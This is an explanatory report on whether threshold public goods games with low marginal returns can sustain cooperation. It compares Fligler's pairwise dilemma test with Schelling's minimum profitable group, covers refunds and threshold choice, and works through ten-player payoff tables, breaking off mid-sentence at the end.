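# Can a Public Goods Game With a Threshold and Low Returns Be Cooperative?

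## The common fund, the threshold and the return on a contribution

A public goods game is a model of a group paying for something that all its members will enjoy. Each player starts with some money and decides, without knowing what the others will do, how much of it to put into a common fund. The fund then benefits every player, including those who put in nothing. Street lighting works this way, because households that don't contribute can still use the light. Economists and game theorists use the game to study why groups so often fail to pay for things that all their members want.

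Organisers of many real funds also set a threshold, a total that the fund must reach before the group gets anything, because a partly completed project, such as half a bridge, is no use to anyone. Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, give the example of the Niagara Mohawk Power Company, which in 1995 invited its customers in upstate New York to add a fixed monthly fee to their electricity bills for twelve months. The company would build an environmentally friendly energy project if enough customers joined, and would otherwise abandon the plan and return the money.

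When each contribution returns little to any one player, it is less clear whether a game like this can be cooperative. Fligler (2026) argues in *Preplay Losing Contracts* that in some restricted versions of the game, players are better off if they all refuse to pay when the return is below a certain level, so nobody then has a reason to create incentives to cooperate. The argument's scope depends on the exact rules of the fund and on what "cooperative" means.

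### What a contribution costs and what it returns

In the simplest version, the linear game, each unit of money in the fund is worth the same amount to every player. This amount is the marginal return, m. (Economists call it the marginal per capita return, or MPCR.) A player's payoff is then

payoff = (starting money − own contribution) + m × (total fund)

The expression in brackets is what the player keeps, and the last term is the player's benefit from everyone's contributions, including their own. The multiplier, a, is the group's total benefit from one contributed unit. It equals m times the number of players, n, so m = a/n.

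The game is a dilemma because *m* is below 1 and *a* is above 1. A player who contributes one unit gets back only *m*, and so loses 1 − *m* whatever the others do. But that unit returns *a* to the group as a whole, a net gain of *a* − 1, so the group does best when everyone contributes everything.

If ten players have one unit each and the multiplier is 3, then m = 0.3. A player who contributes loses 0.7, while the other nine gain 0.3 each, or 2.7 in total, so the group gains 2. If all ten follow their own interest, they keep their money and end with 1 each, whereas they would end with 3 each if they all contributed.

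A fund can have a low return in this sense and still be well worth having, because m shrinks as the group grows. With a multiplier of 3, the marginal return is 0.3 in a group of ten and 0.03 in a group of a hundred, though full contribution triples everybody's money in both. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues trace the worry about large groups to this point in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that members of a large group will rarely pay for a common good because each gets so little from it, which in the linear game means that m is close to zero. The group as a whole gains from contributions only if m is above 1/n, which is one half with two players. A marginal return of 0.3 meets this condition only in groups of four or more.

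### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. In the linear game without a threshold, withholding is dominant for every player if m is below 1, so the only Nash equilibrium is that nobody contributes.

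The two-player prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. In Fligler's version, the police hold two suspects and question them separately. If neither confesses, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves five; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Staying silent is cooperation here and confessing is defection. Fligler converts the sentences into payoffs by subtracting the years from 11, and the four possible results for a suspect are, from best to worst:

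- 11 for defecting while the other cooperates
- 10 when both cooperate
- 6 when both defect
- 1 for cooperating while the other defects

That order of payoffs defines the game, whatever the particular numbers. Defecting is dominant because it yields 11 instead of 10 if the other suspect cooperates, and 6 instead of 1 if the other defects. Yet both suspects would prefer 10 each to the 6 each they get when both defect. A linear fund with two players and m = 0.6 produces the same order: 1.6 for withholding while the other pays, 1.2 when both pay, 1 when neither does, and 0.6 for paying alone.

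In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their choice alone. In a strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, no group of players of any size can gain by changing their choices together. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because the two suspects could raise their payoffs from 6 each to 10 each by changing their choices together.

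A group is usually said to gain only if every member comes out ahead. Fligler instead adds up the members' payoffs, on the grounds that winners can compensate losers with side payments. Suppose a joint change of plan takes one player from 10 to 13 and another from 10 to 9. This isn't a gain under the usual definition, since the second player would refuse, but it is under Fligler's, since the first player could hand over 2 and leave both with 11. A strong equilibrium in Fligler's sense is therefore harder to find, but more robust where it exists.

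### Two kinds of threshold

Adding a threshold to the fund leaves open what happens to money above it, and there are two main models.

In Fligler's, the good grows. Once the fund reaches the threshold the linear formula applies to all the money in it, and any surplus improves the quality of the good. (Fligler's definition has contributions exceeding the threshold, but the proof that follows also counts a fund that just reaches it, which is the more natural reading.)

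In the other model, the good has a fixed size. A bridge, for example, is either built or not, and money beyond its cost adds nothing. Palfrey and Rosenthal, in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analyse a game of this type in which each person contributes either a fixed amount or nothing. In a recent laboratory version, from *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), two participants sort items for recycling. Both benefit once they have recycled 84 items between them, and they gain nothing from recycling more.

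Marks and Croson ran both kinds side by side, which makes the difference easy to see. Their groups had five members with 55 tokens each, and a token was worth one cent to a player who kept it. If the group put in 125 tokens, every member received 50 cents. In one version any further tokens were simply lost, so a player who overpaid by a token was a full cent worse off. In another, each token above 125 gave every member another 0.4 cents, and overpaying cost only 0.6. Since 125 times 0.4 is 50, the good in this second version grows by the linear formula once the group meets the threshold, with a marginal return of 0.4 and a multiplier of 2. (A third version handed the surplus back to contributors in proportion to what each had paid.)

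Real projects often fall between the two models. Rouault and Zoroğlu (2025), in *Designing Rebate Rules in Public Goods Provision*, point to public swimming pools, parks and daycare centres, which improve in steps as funding reaches successive levels.

### The refund

If the group misses the threshold, contributors get their money back under a refund rule, or money-back guarantee, but lose it without one. Crowdfunding sites have used both arrangements, and Rouault and Zoroğlu cite Kickstarter as an example of the first and Indiegogo as an example of the second. Fligler assumes a refund. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, discuss the fixed-size game without one.

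Players might hold back because they fear paying for a project that never happens, or because they hope enough others will pay. The refund addresses only the first reason. It also allows futile contributions to form a Nash equilibrium. If three people in a group of ten offer money toward a threshold of six, they get it back, and none of the ten can gain by changing their choice alone. Palfrey and Rosenthal find that in the fixed-size game, when players do not randomise, a refund keeps every equilibrium that exists without it and can add others.

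### Ten players and a threshold of six

The ten players from before, with one unit each and m = 0.3, now play with a threshold of six, a refund, and a good that grows. Each player either contributes the whole unit or withholds it.

| Number contributing | Each contributor ends with | Each withholder ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 22 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 28 |
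| 10 | 3 | (none) | 30 |

If fewer than six players contribute, their contributions are refunded and everyone ends up where they started. If exactly six contribute, the fund holds 6 units, each worth 0.3 to every player, so each contributor ends up with 1.8. The four players who withheld have 2.8 each, because they also kept their own unit. Each further contributor raises the group's total by 2 and every player's return from the fund by 0.3.

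In every row where the group gets the good, a player who withholds ends with more than one who contributes. A player deciding whether to become the tenth contributor would get 3 by contributing and 3.7 by withholding, and so withholds. Only the sixth contributor gains by contributing, ending with 1.8 instead of 1, so withholding is no longer dominant.

If the good were a fixed size, worth 1.8 to each player once six had contributed, the last row would be different. Ten contributors would have 1.8 each, a total of 18, compared with 22 when exactly six contribute. Full contribution gives the group its highest total only if the good grows with each contribution above the threshold.

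### What "cooperative" can mean

Peña and Nöldeke note that there is little agreement about the mathematical meaning of "cooperation", even for very simple games. If two players have two options each and no two payoffs are equal, a player's four payoffs can be ranked in 24 ways. Five of these rankings include a cooperative action under their definition, compared with twelve under an earlier one by the biologist Martin Nowak. They call an action cooperative if everyone does better when all choose it than when none do, and if switching to it never lowers the other players' combined payoff and sometimes raises it. Contributing in the ten-player game easily meets this definition, but that doesn't establish whether anyone would contribute.

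For a fund with a threshold and low returns, at least five different claims go under the same word.

The weakest condition is that full contribution is best for the group. In the growing version, this requires only a multiplier above 1 and a threshold the group can reach. The ten-player game meets the condition, with 30 against 10.

A second claim is that the game has an equilibrium in which some players contribute. This is false for any m below 1 without a threshold, but a threshold can make it true, because a contribution needed to reach the threshold may return at least as much as the contributor put in. In the ten-player game, six players contributing and four withholding is a Nash equilibrium. It is not a strong equilibrium, because the four withholders could all contribute and raise their payoffs from 2.8 to 3 each.

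Fligler's more demanding standard requires that contributing together leave players better off in every restricted game. A game is restricted when something external, such as a budget cut or a regulation, fixes some players' choices or removes some of their options, but leaves at least two players free to choose. Fligler argues that once others have met the threshold, two players have no reason to contribute together if each contribution is worth half a unit or less to each of them. If so, the ten-player game does not meet the standard.

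A game with no cooperative equilibrium might acquire one if the players first sign an agreement that gives them an incentive to contribute. Fligler proposes a penalty contract (a "losing contract" in the paper), under which players commit before the game to destroy part of their own payoff if they withhold their contribution. Whether players would accept the contract depends on whether signing leaves each of them better off than not signing, which is a separate question from whether the contract works once everyone has signed.

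People's behavior matches the equilibria poorly in both directions. Weimann and colleagues had groups of about a hundred play the linear game with a marginal return of 0.02 and no threshold. The only equilibrium is to pay nothing, but their subjects still contributed part of their money. In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) note that a minimum project size creates new equilibria that are better for everybody, but players in their one-shot experiment often failed to coordinate on them. Thresholds that the experimenters imposed were ineffective at best and often made matters worse.

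## The case that low returns leave nothing worth securing

All ten players in the example do better if everyone contributes than if nobody does. Fligler looks instead at the case where only a few players still have a choice. If the marginal return is below one half, the last two players to decide can both be better off keeping their money, in which case an incentive that made them contribute would leave both worse off.

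### Planning for players who lose their options

A group has to set up its incentives before anyone pays, and a budget cut or a new regulation may restrict the game between those two steps. Fligler wants incentives that still work after any such restriction, no matter how few players still have a choice.

Suppose ten towns plan to build a shared flood barrier, and each town's payment makes it higher. A national law requires eight of them to pay, and the other two can choose whether to. Those two have no reason to bind themselves to pay unless they do better when both pay than when neither does. The difference between all ten paying and none paying no longer matters to their decision, because the other eight will pay anyway.

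### A dilemma for every pair

The usual test for a dilemma among many players compares everyone contributing with no one contributing. Under Fligler's stricter definition, a game with n players is a prisoner's dilemma if fixing the choices of any n − 2 or fewer players, no matter how, leaves the remaining players in a prisoner's dilemma.

The definition isn't circular, because each step involves fewer players and the last step is the classical two-player game. When every player has just two options, the definition requires any two players to face the prisoner's dilemma's order of payoffs when everyone else's choices are held fixed. When players have several contribution levels, Fligler ranks the levels from most to least cooperative and applies the same test to neighbouring levels, such as three units and four.

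One of Fligler's examples has three players. These are player 1's payoffs:

| Choices of players 1 and 2 | If player 3 cooperates | If player 3 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 defects | 8 | 6 |
| Both cooperate | 7 | 5 |
| Both defect | 5 | 3 |
| Only player 2 defects | 4 | 2 |

Player 3's defection lowers player 1's payoff by two units in every row but does not change the order of the rows. Players 1 and 2 are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma whatever player 3 does, and the same is true of the other two pairs.

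Fligler proves that games of this kind keep the main features of the two-player dilemma. Every player gains when others become more cooperative, and if all players have the same number of options, everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect. In that case, a game that passes the test on pairs also passes the usual comparison between full cooperation and none. But a game can pass the usual comparison and still contain pairs who would rather defect together.

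Such pairs can prevent full cooperation from being a strong equilibrium. In another of Fligler's examples, three players get 8 each if all cooperate. No player gains by defecting alone, but any two who defect together get 11 each and leave the third with 1. The group's total falls from 24 to 23, so full cooperation is still best for the group.

### Applying the definition above a threshold

No fund with a refund and a threshold of three units or more can pass this test as stated. If everyone else withholds, two players with one unit each cannot reach the threshold, so they end up with the same money whether or not they contribute and face no dilemma.

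Fligler deals with this by applying the test only where the fund is sure to reach the threshold. In a "public goods game of order c", where c is the threshold, a restricted game must be a prisoner's dilemma if the fund reaches c even when the players who are still free choose their least cooperative options.

In the ten-player game with a threshold of six, the test therefore applies to any two players when at least six of the other eight contribute. It excludes pairs whose contributions determine whether the group reaches the threshold.

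### Why the multiplier must exceed half the group

Take two players whose fund has already passed the threshold, and let each add one unit. Each gives up 1. Each then gets back a/n from their own unit and another a/n from the other player's, which makes 2a/n. Both gain if

2a/n > 1, or equivalently a > n/2.

In other words, each player must value two units in the fund more than one unit kept. The derivation assumes that contributions rise in equal steps for every player and that the benefit depends on the size of the fund, not on who paid into it.

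Since m = a/n, the condition is the same as m > 1/2, whatever the size of the group. The usual condition for a dilemma is only that the multiplier exceeds 1, or m > 1/n. The two conditions coincide when there are two players and move apart as the group grows:

| Players | Multiplier needed for the group to gain | Multiplier needed for every pair to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 1 | above 1 |
| 4 | above 1 | above 2 |
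| 10 | above 1 | above 5 |
| 100 | above 1 | above 50 |

In a group of 100, each unit in the fund would have to produce more than 50 units of benefit to meet Fligler's condition. Many games that economists study as social dilemmas fall far short of that. *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2014) uses the usual condition, and its experiments include groups of 60 with a marginal return of 0.02. That return is just above 1/60, so the game counts as a social dilemma under the usual condition, but it is far below Fligler's threshold of one half.

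### Two players left to decide

If eight of the ten players are certain to contribute, the fund passes the threshold of six whatever the other two choose. The table shows the payoff to one of those two with the multiplier of 3 used so far and with a multiplier of 6, which raises the marginal return from 0.3 to 0.6.

| What the two players do | Payoff if a = 3 | Payoff if a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| This player withholds, the other contributes | 3.7 | 6.4 |
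| Both contribute | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Both withhold | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| This player contributes, the other withholds | 2.7 | 5.4 |

With a multiplier of 3, the eight units already in the fund are worth 2.4 to each player. If the two remaining players both withhold, each has 3.4, which is the 2.4 plus the unit they kept. If both contribute, the fund rises to ten units and each has 3.0. Withholding is dominant for both players and also gives them the outcome they both prefer.

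With a multiplier of 6, withholding is still dominant, but the pair now ends with 5.8 each when they could have had 6.0. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and both would gain from an arrangement that made them contribute. (At a multiplier of exactly 5, they get 5.0 either way, which is why Fligler's inequality is strict.)

At the lower multiplier, side payments within the pair can't make contributing worthwhile for both players. Their combined payoff is 6.8 if both withhold, 6.4 if one contributes and 6.0 if both do. Moving money between them doesn't change those totals, so no deal between them can leave both better off than withholding. Their withholding does, however, leave each of the other eight players 0.6 worse off.

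The result also doesn't depend on all eight others contributing. If only six of them contribute, the two get 2.4 each by contributing and 2.8 each by withholding. The difference is again 0.4, because in a linear fund the return on a pair's money is the same however much the others contribute.

### From pairs to larger groups

The same calculation works for any number of players. If s players each add one unit to a fund that has passed its threshold, each gives up 1 and gets back s × m. They gain if sm is above 1. With a marginal return of 0.3, and with everyone outside the group contributing, the payoffs are:

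| Players free to choose | Each gets if all of them contribute | Each gets if none of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

When m is 0.3, two or three players do better by withholding together, but four do better by contributing together. The smallest profitable group, k*, is the smallest whole number above 1/m, which is four here because 1/m is about 3.3.

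The usual condition for a dilemma is that k*, the size of the smallest profitable group, is no larger than the whole group. Fligler's condition is that k* equals 2. Pairs are the hardest case because each member's return rises with every player who joins, so if two players gain by contributing together, any larger number does too. The ten-player game meets the usual condition but not Fligler's, since its k* is 4.

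### Where the smallest profitable group comes from

The idea is much older than Fligler's paper. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) studied either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. Hockey players went without helmets because the others did, though one player thought nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

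Schelling's definition of a many-person prisoner's dilemma has four parts:

- Everyone has the same two options and the same payoffs.
- One option is best for each person whatever the others do.
- Everyone is better off the more of the others choose the opposite option.
- There is a number k, greater than 1, such that k or more people who choose that opposite option do better than if everyone had followed their own interest, while fewer than k do not.

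The last part describes the smallest profitable group. Its members may resent the people who benefit without joining, but they still come out ahead.

How k changes with the size of the population depends on the case. If a lighthouse is worth the same to each shipowner however many others use it, a fixed number of shipowners can cover its cost no matter how many ships sail past for free. If enough vessels hunt whales without limit, however, no number of restrained whalers will gain from their restraint. The linear fund is like the lighthouse, since with m at 0.3, k* is four whether the group has ten members or a thousand.

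The political scientist Russell Hardin used the same number in *Collective Action* to correct Mancur Olson's claim about large groups. According to notes on the book at adambrown.info, Hardin defined k as the size of a subgroup that "just barely stands to benefit" from providing the good without help from the rest. A group's chance of getting the good then depends on k, and only indirectly on the group's size.

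Economists who study coalitions derived the same number in a different way. In *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) trace their approach to work on cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues (1983), which Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) applied to environmental agreements. In this literature, a coalition is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. If all players are identical and the coalition can enforce its members' commitments, only the smallest profitable coalition is stable. In a larger one, any member could leave and the rest would still find it worthwhile to contribute.

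In *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, Burger and Kolstad (2008) use the same payoff formula as the linear fund and round 1/m up to a whole number to get the size of the stable coalition. They require members only to break even, so a marginal return of 0.25 gives a coalition of four. If every member had to gain, it would take five. Weimann and colleagues note that the experimental economists Davis and Holt called such a coalition the "minimum profitable coalition" in 1993 and expressed its size as a share of the group, which would be 40 percent in the ten-player game.

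### The same test, considered and rejected

In the 1973 paper, Schelling also considered a condition very close to Fligler's definition, that any subset of the players must still be in a dilemma once the choices of the rest are fixed. Schelling left this out of the definition because, as he later explained, a coalition of contributors can be "too large". If it grows far enough beyond k, the people outside it have no reason to form their own.

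The ten-player fund shows how this happens when there is no threshold, so that any contribution counts. Four players can agree to contribute and raise their payoffs from 1 to 1.2. The six outsiders now have 2.2 each, and four of them can form a second coalition that raises its members' payoffs to 2.4. The remaining two players have 3.4 each and would fall to 3.0 if they both contributed, which puts them in the same position as the last two players in Fligler's argument. In this game, outsiders can gain by contributing together only if six or fewer players already contribute.

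Schelling thought this was ordinary in dilemmas among many people, and so a reason not to require a dilemma in every group of remaining players. He wanted to know how large a coalition must be to benefit its members, and for that purpose it doesn't matter if the last few people have nothing to gain from joining. It matters to Fligler, who wants a single set of incentives to be right for whichever players are left. Fligler's definition suits that aim, but a fund's failure to meet it is weak evidence that cooperation in general is of no use in that fund.

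### How far the conclusion reaches

Fligler concludes that when a is n/2 or less, some restricted games have players who prefer to defect together, and that under such restrictions there would be "no reason to create incentives to cooperate". The paper's proofs about equilibrium also might not hold for small groups when returns are this low. Fligler leaves agreements for funds with lower returns to future research, so the paper doesn't settle whether another arrangement could help such funds.

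The claim that low returns leave nothing worth securing is hard to dispute when applied to the players who are still free to choose. At a multiplier of 3, an incentive strong enough to make the last two players contribute would leave each of them 0.4 worse off. If such restrictions were common, a group would have good reason to hesitate before binding all its members in advance.

How common these cases are is a separate question. A budget cut alone can't produce one, because it removes a player's ability to pay, and these cases require eight players who are unable to withhold payment. Fligler generally assumes that restrictions remove a player's most cooperative options first. If eight of the ten players lost the option to contribute, the fund could hold at most two units, short of its threshold of six. The eight must either be obliged to pay, like the towns with the flood barrier, or have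 paid already. Fligler's definition includes such cases because it allows the fixed players to have made any choice.

The argument also applies only to restrictions that leave fewer than k* players free to choose. If six players are certain to contribute and four have yet to decide, the four gain by contributing together, even though the marginal return is well below one half.

Even when the marginal return is low, a group can earn more if everyone contributes than if nobody does. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) calculates this gain for the linear games in its experiments, where each player had 50 tokens a round, worth a cent each if kept. With ten players and a marginal return of 0.3, as in the running example, each player would earn 1.00 experimental dollar more per round under full contribution than under no contribution. At the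 same marginal return, the gain per player was 0.10 in groups of four and 14.50 in groups of a hundred. In all three group sizes, two players would lose money if only they contributed.

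## The case that a threshold makes contributing worthwhile

Fligler's argument applies to players whose fund has already reached its threshold. When the fund is just short of the threshold, one more unit can provide the whole good, and the player who contributes it may get back more than they put in. A threshold can therefore turn part of the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which enough players would be willing to contribute if the group could agree on who should.

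The political scientists Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward argued along these lines in 1982. They pointed out that many environmental goods are somewhat lumpy. A lake or a fishery keeps most of its value until use passes some critical level, and then the value collapses. They thought that groups providing lumpy goods often face a game of chicken instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but would rather give way than have both hold out.

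### The decisive contribution

A contribution is decisive if the fund would miss its threshold without it. Suppose that exactly t players contribute one unit each, where t is the threshold. Each of them receives mt from the fund. A contributor who withdrew would sink the project and end up with 1, the unit they started with, so contributing is better if

mt > 1.

The players who withhold have no reason to join, because contributing another unit would cost them 1 and return only m. So when mt exceeds 1, it is a Nash equilibrium for exactly t players to contribute. This condition is equivalent to the threshold being at least k*, the size of the smallest profitable group.

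With a marginal return of 0.3, a threshold of three is too low to make contributing worthwhile, because three contributors would end with only 0.9 each, less than the 1 each would keep by withholding. At a threshold of four, four contributors end with 1.2 each. At a threshold of six, the sixth contributor ends with 1.8 instead of 1, a gain of 0.8. Only 0.3 of that 1.8 comes from the player's own unit. The other 1.5 comes from the five units already on offer, which the organiser would hand back if the sixth player withheld.

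If the good has a fixed size and is worth v to each player, a player gains by contributing a decisive unit when v is above 1, whatever the threshold. Palfrey and Rosenthal find that having the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium in this game with or without a refund. The value of such a good is often easier to compare across groups as a step return, its total value to the group divided by the threshold. A good worth 1.8 to each of ten players, with a threshold of six, has a step return of 18/6, or 3. A player gains by contributing a decisive unit if the step return is above the number of players divided by the threshold, which is about 1.7 here.

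Both conditions assume that a player gives a whole unit or nothing. In Bagnoli and Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), people can give any amount towards a streetlight, and they get their money back if the total falls short of its cost. Any set of contributions is then an equilibrium if it adds up to exactly the cost and nobody gives more than the light is worth to them.

Letting players contribute fractions of a unit helps a low-return fund considerably. If all ten players gave 0.6 towards the threshold of six, each would end with 2.2. Even a threshold of two would work if everyone gave 0.2, because each would receive 0.6 from the fund. A threshold below k* is a problem only when a few players have to meet it by contributing whole units.

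### Two players near the threshold

Fligler's test fixes the choices of eight players and looks at the remaining two. The table applies this test to the ten-player game with a threshold of six, but also includes the cases that Fligler's definition leaves out. It shows the payoffs for one of the two players.

| Others who contribute | Both contribute | Only this player contributes | Only the other contributes | Neither contributes |
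|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

When four others contribute, the two players are in a coordination game. Both gain 0.8 if they both contribute, but neither can secure the good alone. When five others contribute, they are in Taylor and Ward's game of chicken. The group needs one more unit, and each player would like the other to supply it but would supply it rather than lose the good. When six or more others contribute, both players prefer that neither of them does, as Fligler says.

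No row is a prisoner's dilemma. At this return, a pair either has good reason to get at least one member to contribute or gains nothing from contributing together.

How often each row applies depends on how many players contribute. Ten players form 45 pairs. If exactly six contribute, the 15 pairs of contributors are in the row for four others, the 24 mixed pairs are in the row for five, and only the 6 pairs of withholders are in the part of the table that Fligler's argument describes. If all ten contribute, all 45 pairs are in the bottom row, and any two players would do better by dropping out together. So with a threshold of six, the argument from low returns is strong against full contribution but weak against reaching the threshold.

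### What the refund protects

With a refund and a threshold of at least k*, no contributor can lose money. A contributor gets the unit back if the fund falls short and receives at least mt, which is more than 1, if it succeeds. Without a threshold, a lone contributor to the same fund would end with 0.3.

The guarantee depends on both the refund and the threshold of six. With a refund but a threshold of three, three contributors could still end with 0.9 each. A contributor could lose the whole unit if the threshold were six and there were no refund.

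Contributing can be safe from loss and still not be the best choice. If up to four others contribute, a player's choice makes no difference. If exactly five do, contributing earns the player 0.8 more than not contributing, and if six or more do, it earns 0.7 less. A player who is unsure what the others will do should therefore contribute only if the chance that exactly five others contribute is more than seven-eighths of the chance that six or more do.

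Still, Palfrey and Rosenthal find that every equilibrium in which players randomise without a refund has a corresponding equilibrium with a refund in which the expected number of contributors is higher.

### Failure is also an equilibrium

With a threshold of six, the fund also has equilibria in which it fails, with any number of offers from none to four. (Five offers are not an equilibrium, because a sixth player would gain by joining.)

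Bagnoli and Lipman argue that failures of this kind are fragile when there is a refund. Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. Both giving nothing is a Nash equilibrium. But neither has reason to offer 0.6 or more, since a smaller offer is never worse and sometimes better. Each can then expect the other to offer less than 0.6, so an offer of 0.4 or less cannot get the light built. Once both offer more than 0.4, either can profitably close any remaining gap.

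Bagnoli and Lipman use this kind of reasoning to prove that the group always builds the light if it is worth more to them than it costs. The equilibria in which they build it are also strong, meaning that no group of players can gain by deviating together.

This is the most favourable theoretical result for a threshold with a refund, but its assumptions are demanding. Everyone must know what the good is worth to everyone else. Each person must also assume that the others won't make foolish offers, and that the others assume this too.

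Differences between players can remove the failure equilibrium. An, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and Coordination in Threshold Public Goods Games with Asymmetric Players*, study a good of fixed size that is worth at least as much to each player as all the money that player has. Failure is then an equilibrium only if no player can profitably reach the threshold alone. In their two-player examples, the pair can raise 60. If each can raise 30, failure is an equilibrium at any threshold above 30, but if one can raise 48 and the other 12, it is an equilibrium only at thresholds above 48.

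That doesn't work with a low-return fund that grows with each contribution, where a rich player who contributed all six units alone would get 1.8 back.

Even players determined to reach the threshold have to settle who contributes. Spiller and Bolle (2017) note in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games* that, with a threshold of t, every set of exactly t contributors is a separate equilibrium. The ten-player game has 210 such sets for a threshold of six. Players rank these equilibria differently, because contributors end with 1.8 and non-contributors end with 2.8.

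### Nobody pays beyond the threshold

The group earns a total of 22 with six contributors and 30 with ten. Once six people have contributed, however, the threshold gives the others no reason to join them, because whoever contributed a seventh unit would lose a net 0.7.

Bagnoli and Lipman found the same weakness when they allowed more than one streetlight. In their example, two people each value the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so building both is best for the pair. But if they raise 2.3 between them, at least one of them must be giving 1 or more. That person can give 1 less, lose only the second light, and be better off by 0.3. Contributions hold up only if a small cut by one person causes a large drop in what the group gets, which doesn't happen in a fund that grows smoothly above its threshold.

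Their remedy is to collect the money in rounds, with a new target and a new refund each time. In the ten-player fund, once six players have paid, the organiser could set a second target of ten and accept the last four units only if all four came in. Each of the remaining players would then end with 3.0 if all four paid and 2.8 otherwise, so any one of them could again cause the target to be missed by not paying.

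The second step has to be at least four units for this to work, because k* is four. With a second target of eight, two players would each contribute one unit and get back only 0.6, so they would refuse. Fligler's objection about the last two players therefore limits how small an organiser can make the steps when each player contributes a whole unit.

### Raising the threshold

An organiser could instead set a single threshold of ten. Every contribution is then necessary, so if everyone else contributes, a player gets 3 by contributing and 1 by withholding. The last two players, who got 3.4 each by withholding when the threshold was six, would now bring everyone down to 1 if they withheld. Full contribution is a strong equilibrium, because any group that withheld would lose the good for its own members too.

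When the project could go ahead with less money, the threshold is a rule that somebody chose to impose. *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Myatt and Wallace, 2005) compares it to the quorum of an academic committee. A meeting with few members could still make useful decisions, but the committee doesn't allow it to, so that members have a reason to attend.

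The organiser may find the rule hard to enforce. If nine players have paid, going ahead gives the group 28, while returning the money leaves it with 10. All ten players would then want to waive the rule. A player who expects this has no reason to be the tenth contributor. As Myatt and Wallace note, the economist Bengt Holmström made this objection in 1982 and concluded that such a scheme needs an outsider to enforce it.

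With a threshold of ten, the fund also fails if any player is unable to pay. The table, calculated for this report, assumes that each of the ten players is able to pay with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that exactly t of those able to pay do so. The group gains 2 from each unit, or 2t if the fund succeeds.

| Threshold (t) | Group gain if the fund succeeds | Chance that at least t players are able to pay | Expected group gain |
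|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 35% | 7.0 |
| 9 | 18 | 74% | 13.2 |
| 8 | 16 | 93% | 14.9 |
| 7 | 14 | 99% | 13.8 |
| 6 | 12 | 99.8% | 12.0 |

A threshold of eight does best, and requiring all ten players to contribute does worse than any of the other four thresholds. The best threshold depends on how reliable the players are. It is seven if each player can contribute with probability 0.8, and nine if the probability is 0.95. A threshold of ten is best only when the players are very reliable, and at 0.99 it is only slightly better than nine (18.1 against 17.9).

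The calculation assumes that the players always agree on which of them will contribute. This assumption favors lower thresholds, because the players have less to agree on when the threshold is close to the number of players.

Myatt and Wallace give a different reason for caution about high targets. Their model has no refund, so a player who contributes to a failed project loses the money. Game theorists call a choice risk dominant when it is the safer one for players who are very unsure of each other. In this model, contributing meets that standard only if one person's benefit from the good is at least the cost of the whole project to everybody, so targets above that level are self-defeating.

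In a linear fund, t units are worth mt to one person and cost t in all, so the condition fails at every threshold when m is below 1. By this standard, no threshold can make contributing to a low-return fund worthwhile unless contributors get their money back if the fund misses the threshold. With a refund and a threshold of ten, contributing is never worse than withholding, and it is better if the other nine pay.

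### Players who learn from results

Most of these arguments assume that players reason about one another, but evolutionary models do not. In these models, groups form at random from a large population, and whichever choice has been earning more becomes more common.

In *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) list what a player gains by switching from withholding to contributing, for each possible number of other contributors. They show that the number of times the gain changes sign along this list limits how many mixtures of contributors and withholders a population can settle into. In the ten-player fund with a threshold of six and a refund, the gain is zero with up to four other contributors, 0.8 with five and −0.7 with six or more.

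For funds in which a decisive contribution pays, their results give the following patterns:

| Rules | Gain from switching as more others contribute | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | Always negative | Nobody contributes |
| Threshold between 2 and n − 1, no refund | Negative, then positive, then negative | Nobody contributes, or a stable mixture if costs are low enough and enough people contribute at the start |
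| Threshold of n, no refund | Negative, then positive | Everyone or nobody contributes, depending on the start |
| Threshold between 2 and n − 1, refund | Zero, then positive, then negative | A stable mixture |
| Threshold of n, refund | Zero, then positive | Everyone contributes |

The refund changes the outcome because it removes the negative numbers at the start of the list. Rare contributors in a population of withholders then lose nothing, and they gain whenever enough of them happen to meet, so failure is still a Nash equilibrium but not a stable one.

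A stable mixture can still perform badly. With a threshold of six, the ten-player fund settles where about 52 percent of the population contributes. A random group of ten then reaches the threshold only 42 percent of the time, because nobody has arranged who should pay. The same calculation for higher thresholds gives a very different picture:

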